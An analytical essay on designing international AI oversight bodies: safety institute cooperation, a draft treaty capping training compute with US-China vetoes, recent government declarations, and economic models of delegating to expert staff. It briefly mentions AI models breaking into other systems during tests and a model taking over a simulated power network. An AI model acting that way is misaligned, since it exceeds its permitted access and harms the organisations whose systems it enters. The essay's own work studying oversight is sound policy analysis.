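Britain and the United States signed a partnership in April 2024 to run joint tests and exchange staff. Later that year, their institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. An engineer on secondment learns things that rarely reach a published report, such as which tests proved useless. *Safer together*, a 2024 article based on a study by the non-profit The Future Society and written before either government had renamed its institute, recommends more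 such exchanges. It also warns that institutes that rely heavily on one another could suffer if political change ended the cooperation.

The staff also have reasons to share selectively. Adan and colleagues see little risk in exchanging software for running tests, definitions of an AI incident or advice on setting up an institute. They expect more caution about sharing a model's internal design or techniques for drawing out its hidden abilities, since a rival could use either to build stronger systems. Test results are harder to classify, because sharing them would save duplicate work and inform members about models they can't test themselves, but a company may refuse a voluntary test if it expects ten governments to see the results.

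For tests that touch on national security, Adan and colleagues suggest sharing methods only among countries that already exchange intelligence. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States have done so for decades. Kenya and Singapore would belong to the same network but know less about the most dangerous capabilities. They would have to trust the other members' conclusions, much as most members of the IAEA's Board of Governors have to trust a few governments' satellites.

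### A secretariat, and somewhere to report

Adan and colleagues proposed a small secretariat with permanent places for the countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States, and one to three rotating places for others. Countries with established institutes would vote, those with newer programmes could join working groups without a vote, and companies could only observe. Selected Chinese researchers or universities might take part on similar terms, which would avoid a decision on admitting China's government.

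*Safer together* compares three places to put a secretariat:

| Secretariat | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Moves between members | No country dominates the agenda | Priorities shift and experience gets lost |
| Stays in one country | Continuity | Other members may suspect bias |
| Sits in the UN or OECD | Wider legitimacy and shared funding | Slow procedures and less attention to the most advanced models |

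Britain's role as coordinator is closest to the second arrangement. The Global Partnership on AI had a similar problem, because its members came to feel that it belonged to the two countries whose centres organised its work.

A secretariat would help the testers organise themselves, but they would still have no ministers to report to. Burnham wants to use the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. His office says that the institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the group's meeting in Miami. He hopes that leaders will then agree a "Manchester Compact", under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. Technical staff would prepare a text for politicians to negotiate. China, India and Russia belong to the G20 but not to the network, so the standards would go to governments that had no part in writing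 them. Others want to go further and create a new institution by treaty.

The objection to formalising the network is that it would slow the engineers down and bring politics into their work. A secretariat inside the UN or OECD might need months to clear a test that three institutes can now arrange by email. Companies might share less with an organisation that included more governments. If ministers had to approve joint tests by consensus, the United States could block a test of an American model or delay publication of the results.

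The warning about delay is convincing, and the network's first three exercises support it. The warning about politics is weaker, because politics affected the institutes even without a council. Ministers changed the institutes' tasks, and a dispute over access left Britain without a model it had expected to test. A council could not have forced the United States to share Mythos 5.1, but regular meetings would at least have given the other nine members an occasion to ask for the American results, and the US minister would have had to answer in front of them. The council would not need to approve every test. Staff could still choose methods and publish routine results, and only disputes over access would go to ministers.

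### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered about fifty participants in Paris. The meeting ended with a joint text, which the French presidency calls the Paris Call and the Dutch government published in English as the Paris Declaration. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, governments, developers and researchers promised a common framework for assessing and managing the risks of advanced models, and said they would build on the network's work.

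The evaluations will focus on cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. The signatories will collect their published results in one public place. They also agreed to improve early warnings of serious incidents and to study a new mechanism for international cooperation. Governments plan to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm. Developers promised to build shutdown mechanisms into their systems.

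For the network, this means moving from agreeing on methods to supplying results that the public can compare. Someone has to collect the reports, check that institutes measured the same thing, and decide what to leave out for security. This ongoing work strengthens the case for a permanent staff, but not yet for a council.

ABC Color lists leaders from Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone at the meeting. Together with Macron, they are very probably the nine leaders who signed alongside the companies. Only four of the nine countries, Britain, Canada, France and Japan, have their own seat in the network, although Finland and the Netherlands belong through the EU. Others can still sign the text. The United States did not sign, but it sent its Treasury secretary to the meeting.

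## Designs for a new international AI agency

The AI safety institutes can test a model, but no council of governments has to act on the results. Researchers have designed new agencies that would have both a technical secretariat and a council. The most detailed design is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025).

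The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group, has long warned that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could wipe out humanity. A treaty drafted by its staff would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while letting people keep using the AI they already have. The staff concede that governments don't yet have the will to sign it. The draft specifies who may change a technical limit and how long the change lasts, so readers who don't share the institute's fears can still check how the technical secretariat and the council of governments would work together.

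### What the staff and the two governments would control

The treaty would mainly restrict training, the computation that gives a model its abilities. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes a systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 operations.

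Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but they count computing operations instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

Member states would also have to place any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in declared facilities open to inspectors. Inspectors would therefore have access to the computers before training began, whereas the testers in the invented case had to bargain with a company for access to a finished model.

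The technical secretariat would be a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first two members, would oversee the staff, set policy and adopt the budget, which Council members would fund. The Council would act only by consensus, and any member could also veto a staff decision. Other states could join the treaty without joining the Council, which might invite some of them to its debates.

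The draft's commentary compares this Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the two are only slightly alike, since the Board has 35 members and none has a veto. A UN Security Council reduced to two permanent members would be a closer comparison.

The Executive Council would appoint the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and could recall him. Because the Council needs consensus, neither government could dismiss him alone, so he would be better protected from a single hostile government than José Bustani was at the chemical weapons agency. But either government could refuse him a second term or block the budget. Article III, which sets up the organs, has no rule for extending the previous year's budget if the two can't agree.

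### A training limit changes

Suppose a research group finds a way to train models with a tenth of the computing previously needed. A run of 5 × 10^21 operations, which nobody has to report, could then produce a model that used to take 5 × 10^22 operations and need approval. On the draft's assumptions about chip speed, 16 H100s could finish such a run in less than four days.

The technical staff confirm the discovery. The Director-General wants to lower the reporting limit from 10^22 to 10^21 operations so that inspectors see these runs again. He would normally propose the change to the Council, but he can enact it immediately if waiting would create a security risk, and he does so on 1 March. From that day, a laboratory planning a run of this size must report it, show the staff its training code and data, and wait for approval.

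Under the draft's default rule, an emergency change made by the staff lapses after thirty days unless both members of the Council, the United States and China, approve it. Suppose the United States agrees, but China, where many universities train models of this size, asks for more time to study the evidence. If China hasn't approved the change by 31 March, the old limit returns, even without a veto.

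China might be able to veto the new limit sooner. According to Scher and colleagues, the staff's rapid decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member", but Article III does not specify how quickly a veto takes effect. If it takes effect immediately, the limit could end by the evening of 1 March, and thirty days would only be the longest it could last without approval.

It is also unclear what happens to an ordinary proposal when the Council does nothing. Article III gives the Council a veto over the staff's recommendations, which suggests that a recommendation stands unless the Council vetoes it. But the same article requires consensus for every "proactive" Council decision, and adopting a new limit could count as one. If ordinary proposals do stand without Council action, the Director-General has an odd incentive to describe an urgent change as an ordinary one, since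 the urgent version would expire after a month.

Article III doesn't forbid him to reissue the same emergency change on 31 March. That would annoy the government that had let it lapse, though it could not recall him without the other government's consent. He would probably not get a second term.

### Where one refusal makes the rules stricter

An individual training run above the reporting limit cannot start until American and Chinese inspectors, both physically present at the facility, approve it in writing. Either side can refuse or demand changes.

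Suppose that the Director-General had instead lowered the 10^24 ban and China had let this change lapse. An American inspector could still refuse to approve large Chinese runs one at a time. The emergency power matters most for runs below the reporting limit, because no inspector examines them. For those runs, one government can remove the protection after thirty days by staying silent.

Once training has begun, the staff can order a pause if they see worrying abilities or behaviour in the model. Either Council member could veto the pause, as the general rule allows for decisions of the Technical Body. A laboratory's own government could therefore restart a run that the staff had stopped, even though the rival government's inspector had approved the run before anyone saw the problem. The rival could respond by refusing the laboratory's next run.

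Governments could also misuse the power to refuse. An inspector might hold up a harmless medical model because of a tariff dispute between the two countries. The staff may exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but each Council member can veto these exemptions too.

### The case for speed

Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement will be most flexible if few parties have to consent to a change. Flexibility matters because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year, so a fixed limit becomes looser over time. After two years at that rate, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what used to take 9 × 10^24.

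Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing required by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years' progress at the usual rate. They would ban such research but don't assume everyone would obey.

Training is also fast. On their assumptions, 1,600 H100s would carry out 10^24 operations in about a week. The EU's AI Board held its first three meetings about three months apart, so a laboratory could finish a dozen such runs between one meeting and the next.

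These figures are strong evidence for letting the staff act before governments have met. They are weaker evidence for a Council of two, because in an emergency the staff have already acted before the Council takes up the matter. The size of the Council affects whether the change lasts. Having fewer vetoes helps the change last, but so would majority voting, which would not require such a small Council. The nuclear agency's Board of Governors has 35 seats, and it passed all five of its recent resolutions on Iran.

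Scher and colleagues defend the vetoes more convincingly, arguing that no agreement would work without both the United States and China, and that powerful states join only if it suits their security and economic interests. Neither government is likely to let international staff restrict its most valuable industry unless it can block their decisions.

### Two rivals with vetoes

The obvious objection is that either government could stop the staff from doing their work by vetoing their decisions, refusing to pass their budget or blocking the appointment of a new Director-General. At the nuclear agency, Russia and China voted against reporting Iran to the Security Council and lost, but under the draft's voting rules either of them could have prevented the report. Members of the Executive Council would also have more at stake than most members of the nuclear agency's board had over Iran, because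 many of the staff's decisions would restrict their own companies.

The draft has the same difficulty with challenge inspections, which the Executive Council must approve. If the consensus rule applies to these approvals, the accused power could block an inspection by withholding its vote. At the chemical weapons agency, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council votes to stop it.

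The drafters' first reply is that the United States and China would not depend on the staff, because each would keep its own intelligence services and run its own verification alongside the agency's. If the staff stopped working, the two countries would still be monitoring each other. Smaller members would be worse off, because they would have given up large training runs in return for an assurance that others had done the same, and would have lost the only international body giving that assurance.

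The other reply is that governments would sign such a treaty only once they feared superintelligence, and would then rarely veto a measure against it. This is the design's main assumption, and it is plausible when the evidence is clear, but most technical decisions raise narrower questions. American and Chinese experts might disagree about whether a new method needs only a tenth of the computing. Even if they agreed on that, they might disagree about a limit that would hurt Chinese universities more than American companies, because two governments that fear the same disaster can each expect the other to bear the burden of avoiding it.

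The danger would be smaller if an emergency change that made a limit stricter stood unless both governments rejected it, while any change that loosened a limit still needed both to agree. One government could then no longer undo the staff's work by delaying. But the United States or China might be bound for years by a decision that it alone opposed, and it might leave the treaty or never join. Extending the thirty days to six months would be easier to negotiate and would give governments with honest doubts time to check the evidence, although a government that only wanted to stall would wait longer.

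### How often a decision would survive

A simple calculation shows how much the default rule matters. It uses invented probabilities and assumes that each council member decides independently whether to object.

Suppose that the two members of the Executive Council each independently object to a decision with probability 0.3. If either can stop it, the decision passes with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. In a council of 41 members, like the one at the chemical weapons agency, if each member objected with a probability of only 0.1 and any one of them could stop a decision, it would pass with probability 0.9 to the power of 41, or about 1 per cent.

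| What it takes to stop the decision | 2 members, each objecting with probability 0.3 | 41 members, each objecting with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One objection | Survives 49% of the time | Survives about 1% of the time |
| Objections from three-quarters of the members | Survives 91% of the time | Almost always survives |

With two members, three-quarters means both, and the chance that both object is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. With 41 members, three-quarters means 31, and the chance that at least that many object is almost zero if they decide independently.

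The calculation supports Scher and colleagues on one point. They allow the Executive Council to grow, and each new member would also have a veto. If three more governments joined and each also objected with probability 0.3, the survival rate would fall from 49 to 17 per cent.

Whether a decision stands also depends on how silence is counted. Suppose that each of the two governments approves a decision half the time, objects 30 per cent of the time and does not answer the other 20 per cent. A decision that stands unless a government objects would then stand 49 per cent of the time. A decision that lapses unless both approve, as the Director-General's emergency change does after thirty days, would stand only 25 per cent of the time.

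Governments don't object independently, because allies consult each other and members of a bloc often vote together. If the 41 members formed five blocs, each of which objected as a unit with probability 0.1, a decision open to any single veto would survive 59 per cent of the time rather than 1 per cent. If all 41 always acted together, it would survive 90 per cent of the time under either rule in the table. A large council with vetoes may therefore block fewer decisions than the calculation suggests, and a three-quarters rule gives less protection when most members share an interest.

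Two rivals may tend to object to different decisions, since a limit that hurts one may help the other. Suppose the United States and China each had a veto and each objected to 30 per cent of decisions. If they never objected to the same decision, only 40 per cent would escape a veto, compared with 70 per cent if they always objected together. A rule that required both to object would prevent every veto in the first case and make no difference in the second.

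Governments' objections also depend on how important a decision is. Suppose that two-thirds of the staff's decisions are routine, and each government objects to those with a probability of 0.05. The rest are important, and the probability rises to 0.8. The average is still 0.3. Just over 61 per cent of all decisions now survive, compared with 49 per cent before, but only 4 per cent of the important ones do. A secretariat in this position could report a good record while losing almost all of its important decisions. Its staff might also stop proposing changes that they expected governments to block, which would improve the record further.

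### Other designs

Most other designers have given more thought to what an agency should do than to how it should vote. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four possible bodies. Its authors included Yoshua Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

| Possible body | What its experts would do | Existing bodies like it | Main difficulty |
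|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish a scientific position on benefits and risks | The UN's climate science panel | Politics, and a lack of research on advanced AI |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them and perhaps check compliance | The nuclear agency and the UN's civil aviation agency | Keeping standards up to date and persuading states to join |
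| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, a public-private partnership for vaccines | The same AI can do harm as well as good |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together to make AI safer | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to models, and drawing researchers away from the companies |

The commission closely resembles the UN scientific panel governments created two years later. The AI Safety Project would face the same problem Britain's institute had when Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from it. The collaborative might avoid that problem by building its own models, a possibility Ho and colleagues consider, but its experts would then be assessing their own product.

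Only the governance organization would clearly need both a technical secretariat to check compliance and a council of governments to decide how to respond to a breach. Ho and colleagues thought adequate monitoring would be very hard across major geopolitical divides, though they added that the major powers could share an interest in safety. Separating the commission from the governance organization would also keep the scientists who assess risks apart from the officials who judge states, much as the UN has separated its panel from its Global Dialogue.

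Scher and colleagues, by contrast, centre their plan on verification between the United States and China. They also doubt that standards would be enough, because in their view nobody, including regulators and any international standards body, knows how to make a superintelligence share human values. If they are right, an agency that certified superintelligent models would be certifying something that nobody understood. But many present dangers, such as models that help criminals break into computers, can be reduced without solving that problem. A body that set standards for testing and security could do useful work on those dangers without halting AI, and governments would find it much easier to accept.

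### The Call for Control

Governments have so far asked for much less than a treaty. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal at UN headquarters in New York, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The appeal stayed open for others to endorse, and a day later Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

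The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026), so most of the governments best able to supply an agency with models and experienced testers were missing. Half of the ten members of the network of AI safety institutes did sign, counting the EU through the Commission's president, but Japan and South Korea did not. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), Britain and France took part in November's Paris Call, which the French safety group CeSIA criticised as weak.

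The leaders asked companies to adopt "mandatory" testing before release and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They did not say who would make the testing mandatory. They asked governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

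An institution with these three tasks would need both a technical secretariat and a council of governments. The secretariat's experts would have to establish that a model had crossed a threshold, and governments would then have to meet. If the finding triggered the meeting automatically, the secretariat could make governments consider it, which neither the UN panel nor the institutes can do. Governments could still meet and decide nothing. The signatories proposed no voting rule, and they did not settle whether a developer would have to wait during the governments' discussions.

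They also chose a trigger that is harder to apply than the one Scher and colleagues chose. An inspector can add up the computing for a training run before it starts, but a capability threshold requires somebody to test the model, usually after training, when the developer already has it and may be about to sell it. Capability is closer to what governments worry about, because a run that uses a great deal of computing can produce a harmless model. But test results are easier to dispute than the number of chips used. A developer whose model had taken over a simulated power network, for example, could question the simulation.

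The appeal is not binding. António Guterres welcomed it, and the UN's scientific panel released a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control at the same time, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Guterres has since renewed his request for a risk framework at the Barbados summit. The independent oversight he wants could range from a panel that comments on companies' reports to inspectors with a right of entry, and governments that support the idea may disagree about which form it should take.

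### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which would make up the Executive Council, have preferred to talk directly to each other. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported that senior American and Chinese representatives met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety. The US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after the two countries' presidents met, according to Axios.

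An incident channel between two governments can be fast because one can warn the other without waiting for a council to meet. But each government hears only what the other chooses to report, and neither can send neutral staff to check. If a Chinese laboratory's model broke into another organisation's systems during a test, as American models have done, the US government would have to rely on the Chinese government's account or its own spies.

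Scher and colleagues would still count such a channel as progress. They propose to reach their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, because arms control has usually developed that way. A record of honest incident reports would give both governments some reason to trust shared inspectors later, while the discovery of a concealed incident would give them reason for distrust.

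### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded an intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. The 29 states that signed the founding agreement a year later include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) adds Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan's president also signed the Call for Control, so a government can support both projects.

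Eight more states, among them Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia, signed within weeks, on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). If all 37 signatories complete the process, the two-thirds quorum will be 25 states, and 17 votes will be enough to carry a decision when consensus fails. No state could veto such a vote, so in that respect WAICO's Council could act more easily than the two-member Council that Scher and colleagues propose.

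WAICO has a Council and a Secretariat, but the Secretariat's job is to carry out the Council's decisions, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The founders want AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair", Xinhua reported. The functions listed in RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) include making AI products work together and supporting open-source software. Neither this list nor Magliveras's longer one includes testing or inspection, so neither body appears to have the power to evaluate a model.

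China's stated priorities are similar. Xinhua's Chinese-language service reported on 19 July that WAICO would prioritize building AI capacity and also support the UN's role in AI governance. The governments that ranked capacity-building first before the UN's Geneva meeting would find much of what they wanted in WAICO.

WAICO could come closer to testing through its work on standards. The AI safety institutes found that joint testers need a common way of measuring before they can compare results. WAICO's members could write one, and their national laboratories could apply it to models that anyone can download. To examine an unreleased model, they would need the developer's consent or a government willing to compel access. Xinhua's Chinese-language service reported that membership would not unnecessarily constrain any country's AI development, and a government could cite that assurance if the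 Secretariat asked for access to one of its companies' models.

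## What models and studies of many organisations say about success

Nobody has yet run an AI agency on any of these designs. Economists have worked out when a decision-maker should rely on a better-informed adviser and when to let the adviser decide, and their models explain why a council may learn much less than its experts know. Political scientists have compared more than fifty international organisations to find out why some do their jobs better than others. Their comparisons suggest that organisations do better when governments don't interfere with the staff, although the sample included neither the nuclear agency nor the chemical weapons agency.

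### How much an adviser can say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who has to act on it. In a dual structure, the technical staff are the sender and the council is the receiver. Their interests only partly overlap, and the council can rely only on what the staff tell it.

Suppose the danger of an AI model is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the council can impose a restriction of any strength on the same scale. The council wants the restriction to equal the danger. The staff are more cautious and want it to exceed the danger by a fixed amount, the bias *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the restriction it wants and the one it gets, so a gap of 0.2 is four times as bad as a gap of 0.1.

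Suppose the bias is 0.05. If the council believed any number it heard, staff who found a danger of 0.40 would report 0.45. The council would expect this and subtract 0.05, so the staff would add 0.10, and the council would subtract more. The council would soon learn nothing from exact numbers, but the staff could still report honestly which of three ranges the danger falls in.

| Report | Danger | Council's restriction |
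|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The council sets the restriction at the middle of whichever range the staff report. Staff who find a danger of 0.40 want a restriction of 0.45. If they report "medium", they get 0.30, which is 0.15 too low for them. If they exaggerate and report "high", they get 0.73, which is 0.28 too high. Because the ranges are so wide, staff can only exaggerate by a large amount, and that gives them a restriction further from the one they want.

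For this to work, each range has to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.2. Four ranges would take up at least 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, which doesn't fit on a scale of length 1, so the staff can convey at most three. A range of width *w* adds *w*³/12 to the council's expected loss, so the three together add about 0.016. Without advice, the council would choose 0.5 every time and its expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083, so advice removes about four-fifths of the loss.

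A council that knows its staff lean towards caution can learn from them quite precisely that a model is nearly harmless, but it learns little about how dangerous a harmful model is. If the staff leaned towards leniency, the council would instead learn least about how safe the safer models are.

Crawford and Sobel showed that, under fairly general assumptions, the staff's advice always amounts to naming a range. The council can learn more when its preferences are closer to the staff's. In the example, once the bias reaches 0.25, the staff cannot divide the possibilities into even two ranges, so the advice conveys nothing.

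### When to let the staff decide

The council could also let the staff choose the restriction instead of asking for their advice. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares these two arrangements. Staff with a bias of 0.05 would always set the restriction 0.05 higher than the council wants. The council's loss would be 0.05 squared, or 0.0025, which is less than a sixth of its loss when it takes advice and decides for itself.

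The following figures use the same example and assume that advice is as precise as it can be.

| Staff's bias | Ranges the staff can convey | Loss if the council decides | Loss if the staff decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

The council does better to delegate the decision to its staff whenever their advice would convey any information. When the staff's bias is 0.27, their advice conveys nothing, but the council still does better to delegate because the staff at least respond to the facts. The council does better to keep the decision and guess only when the bias is above about 0.29.

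Dessein found that a decision-maker should generally delegate unless the conflict of interest is too large compared with its own uncertainty. If the council in the example already knew that the danger lay between 0.4 and 0.6, its average loss from guessing 0.5 would be only 0.0033, compared with 0.01 from delegating to staff with a bias of 0.1. The case for delegating is therefore strongest for new kinds of AI model, which governments know least about.

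A council can also delegate within a limit. Suppose the bias is 0.3 and the staff may impose any restriction up to 0.7. They choose the restriction they want when the danger is below 0.4 and the maximum when it is higher. The council's expected loss falls to 0.054, which is lower than if it delegated fully or kept the decision. A rule that lets the staff order a temporary hold on a model's release, but lets only the council extend it, limits the staff in a similar way.

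A veto is a less promising safeguard in these models. Dessein found that keeping one typically leaves the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Staff who fear a veto have reason to propose what will pass rather than what they think best, so their proposals reveal less of what they know. This counts against the design in which the United States and China could each veto staff decisions. It isn't decisive, because the two governments would also want protection from each other, and Dessein's model covers only protection from the decision-maker's own staff.

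The advantage of delegation depends on the council having many options. Sørensen's *Accept or Reject* analyses a decision with only two, such as whether to approve a project. If the decision-maker has no information of its own and the agent's advice is informative, advice and delegation lead to the same outcome, because the agent only needs to convey which option to take and the loss of detail does no harm. A council that can only allow or block the release of a model may therefore lose little by making the final decision itself. A council that sets training limits, lengths of delay and required safeguards needs more detailed information, and has more to gain from leaving the details to the staff.

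*Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes another exception. In its model, a minister hears from a junior official only through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior official blurs some of the reports, which gives the junior official less reason to distort them. For some degrees of disagreement, the minister then does better than by delegating the decision. A council with very cautious testers might learn more from them through a less cautious director.

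### Several governments, costly tests and a public

Governments on a council can want different things. Suppose that most governments want the restriction to equal the danger and the staff want it 0.05 higher, as before, but the developer's home government wants it 0.25 lower. The majority controls the council. If it handed the decision to the staff, its loss would fall from 0.016 to 0.0025, but the home government's loss would rise from about 0.078 (the council's 0.016 plus the square of 0.25) to 0.09. The two sides would therefore disagree about the staff's powers even if they agreed on every fact about every model.

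The basic model also assumes that the staff already know the facts, whereas real testers spend time and money to learn them. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) considers an expert who can always choose a rougher investigation that takes fewer resources. This expert reports everything she knows, because she never spends resources on learning something she would withhold.

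Staff who expect the council to act only on a rating of "low", "medium" or "high" have no reason to run tests that would distinguish a danger of 0.6 from one of 0.8. An auditor would find nothing hidden in their files, because the staff never gathered the missing information. The council could pay for a fixed set of tests in advance. Delegating the decision to staff might also help, because they could then use the extra detail.

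Publication also changes the model by introducing a penalty for false reports. The basic version has none, but an outside laboratory might repeat a published test and expose an exaggeration. When lying carries a penalty, the staff can convey more. A standard format may also help, and the governments and AI companies that signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security in November 2026 agreed to use one when publishing their evaluation findings. Recent theoretical work finds that a standardised label combined with free wording conveys more than either alone when the two sides' interests differ moderately. When their interests are close, free wording alone works better because the label makes the message less precise. None of these models includes a press that rewards alarming reports, which may replace the old bias with a new one in staff who write for newspapers.

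### Who strays, the staff or the governments?

Each of these models assumes that the adviser and the decision-maker want different things, so the obvious worry is that staff will misuse their freedom. Some political scientists share this worry. Roland Vaubel and Axel Dreher have argued that international officials use their freedom to pursue larger budgets and more influence. Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore think that independent bureaucracies develop bad habits, such as treating rules as ends in themselves.

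Ranjit Lall argues in *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017) that governments threaten an organisation's performance more than its officials do. Governments create an organisation to pursue a common aim, but as circumstances change, each finds occasions to use it for its own ends. Officials who want a bigger budget have good reason to do the job well, since donors prefer to fund success. If this is right, the organisations whose staff have the most freedom should perform best.

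Lall tested this on 53 organisations, most of them concerned with economic development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or public health. He measured their performance with ratings that the British, Australian, Swedish, Dutch and Danish governments gave to organisations they helped to fund. The ratings covered matters such as results, cost control and transparency. They were broadly consistent with one another and with surveys that included people in poorer countries, so one donor's foreign policy is unlikely to explain them.

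To measure actual autonomy, Lall surveyed the heads of all 53 organisations. He asked whether the staff proposed policies, drafted the budget and set the governing body's agenda, and whether that body decided by majority or unanimously in practice. He also included the share of funding from sources other than states. To measure formal autonomy, he looked up the same points in each organisation's rules.

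*Making International Institutions Work* (Lall 2023) repeated the exercise with 54 institutions and added a sixth set of ratings, from a network of donor countries. The ratings date from 2008 to 2018 and give 293 observations, each for one institution in one year. The book's averages show how far practice differs from the rules.

| | In the rules | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Staff propose new policies or rules | 56% | 71% |
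| Staff draft the annual budget | 53% | 72% |
| Staff set the governing body's agenda | 55% | 90% |
| Voting (1 = by majority, 0 = unanimous) | 0.60 | 0.25 |

In practice, staff have more say over what reaches the governing body than the rules give them, but single governments also have more power to block it. In almost half the institutions, at least one governing body worked by consensus even though it could have voted by majority. The nuclear agency's Board is unusual in having repeatedly outvoted Russia and China over Iran. Overall, formal and actual autonomy were almost uncorrelated in the book (−0.05) and only modestly correlated in the earlier article (0.35).

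Lall then compared institutions, controlling for the number of members, the differences between members' foreign policies and the number of subjects each institution dealt with. A typical increase in actual autonomy (one standard deviation) was associated with a rise from the middle of the performance ranking to the 74th percentile, while the same increase in formal autonomy was associated with a rise only to the 52nd. The result for actual autonomy held for all six sets of ratings, though it was weaker for the Danish one. Autonomy and the other factors together explained only about 36 per cent of the variation in the average rating.

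Researchers who count an organisation's decisions give more weight to formal rules, such as majority voting, than researchers who ask donors how well it works. The two results are compatible because voting rules can help a council to act, as they did at the chemical weapons agency, without making the organisation work well.

### Two food agencies

Two UN agencies in Rome, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme (WFP), illustrate Lall's point. Both work against hunger, had about 4,000 full-time staff each at the time of Lall's article, and have rules that give staff a good deal of freedom. But out of fifty organisations, the WFP had the eighth-highest average rating from Britain and Australia, and the FAO had the fifth-lowest.

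At the FAO, committees of state delegates propose the main policies, although the constitution gives that task to the Director-General. The governing bodies nearly always decide by consensus, even where the rules provide for a vote. In 1946 the United States and other food exporters blocked a plan for a world food reserve because they feared it would lower prices. John Boyd Orr, the first Director-General, complained that the hungry "wanted bread, and they were to be given statistics". In later decades, when poorer members asked for more aid, rich ones delayed or withheld their contributions. The FAO ended up mostly compiling data, giving advice and writing voluntary guidelines, which threaten nobody's interests.

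At the World Food Programme (WFP), the staff write the plans, the budget and almost every proposal, and the board usually approves them, though its members sometimes vote on politically sensitive matters. During the Cold War, the staff won approval for projects in Cuba, Vietnam and other Soviet allies even though the United States, the WFP's largest donor, informally opposed them. Other researchers have found that the WFP's aid closely follows countries' needs and has little to do with donors' political interests.

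The comparison is persuasive about how governments interfere, but less persuasive about how much harm their interference does. Donors can count the results of emergency food deliveries within weeks, while improving a country's agriculture takes decades and depends on its government, so the FAO might have received worse ratings even if its members had not interfered.

### Does freedom produce success, or the reverse?

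Governments may simply give more freedom to organisations that already do well. Lall tried to rule this out in the article by using instrumental variables, which required a factor that makes an organisation more autonomous but doesn't otherwise affect its performance. He chose the technical complexity of its work, measured by whether staff do their own research and by the share of senior managers with an advanced qualification in the organisation's field. Higher autonomy, as predicted by these measures, was also associated with better performance.

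The weakness is that managers trained in their subject may also run the organisation better, whatever governments do. Lall says he can't verify that complexity has no direct effect and advises caution about the results.

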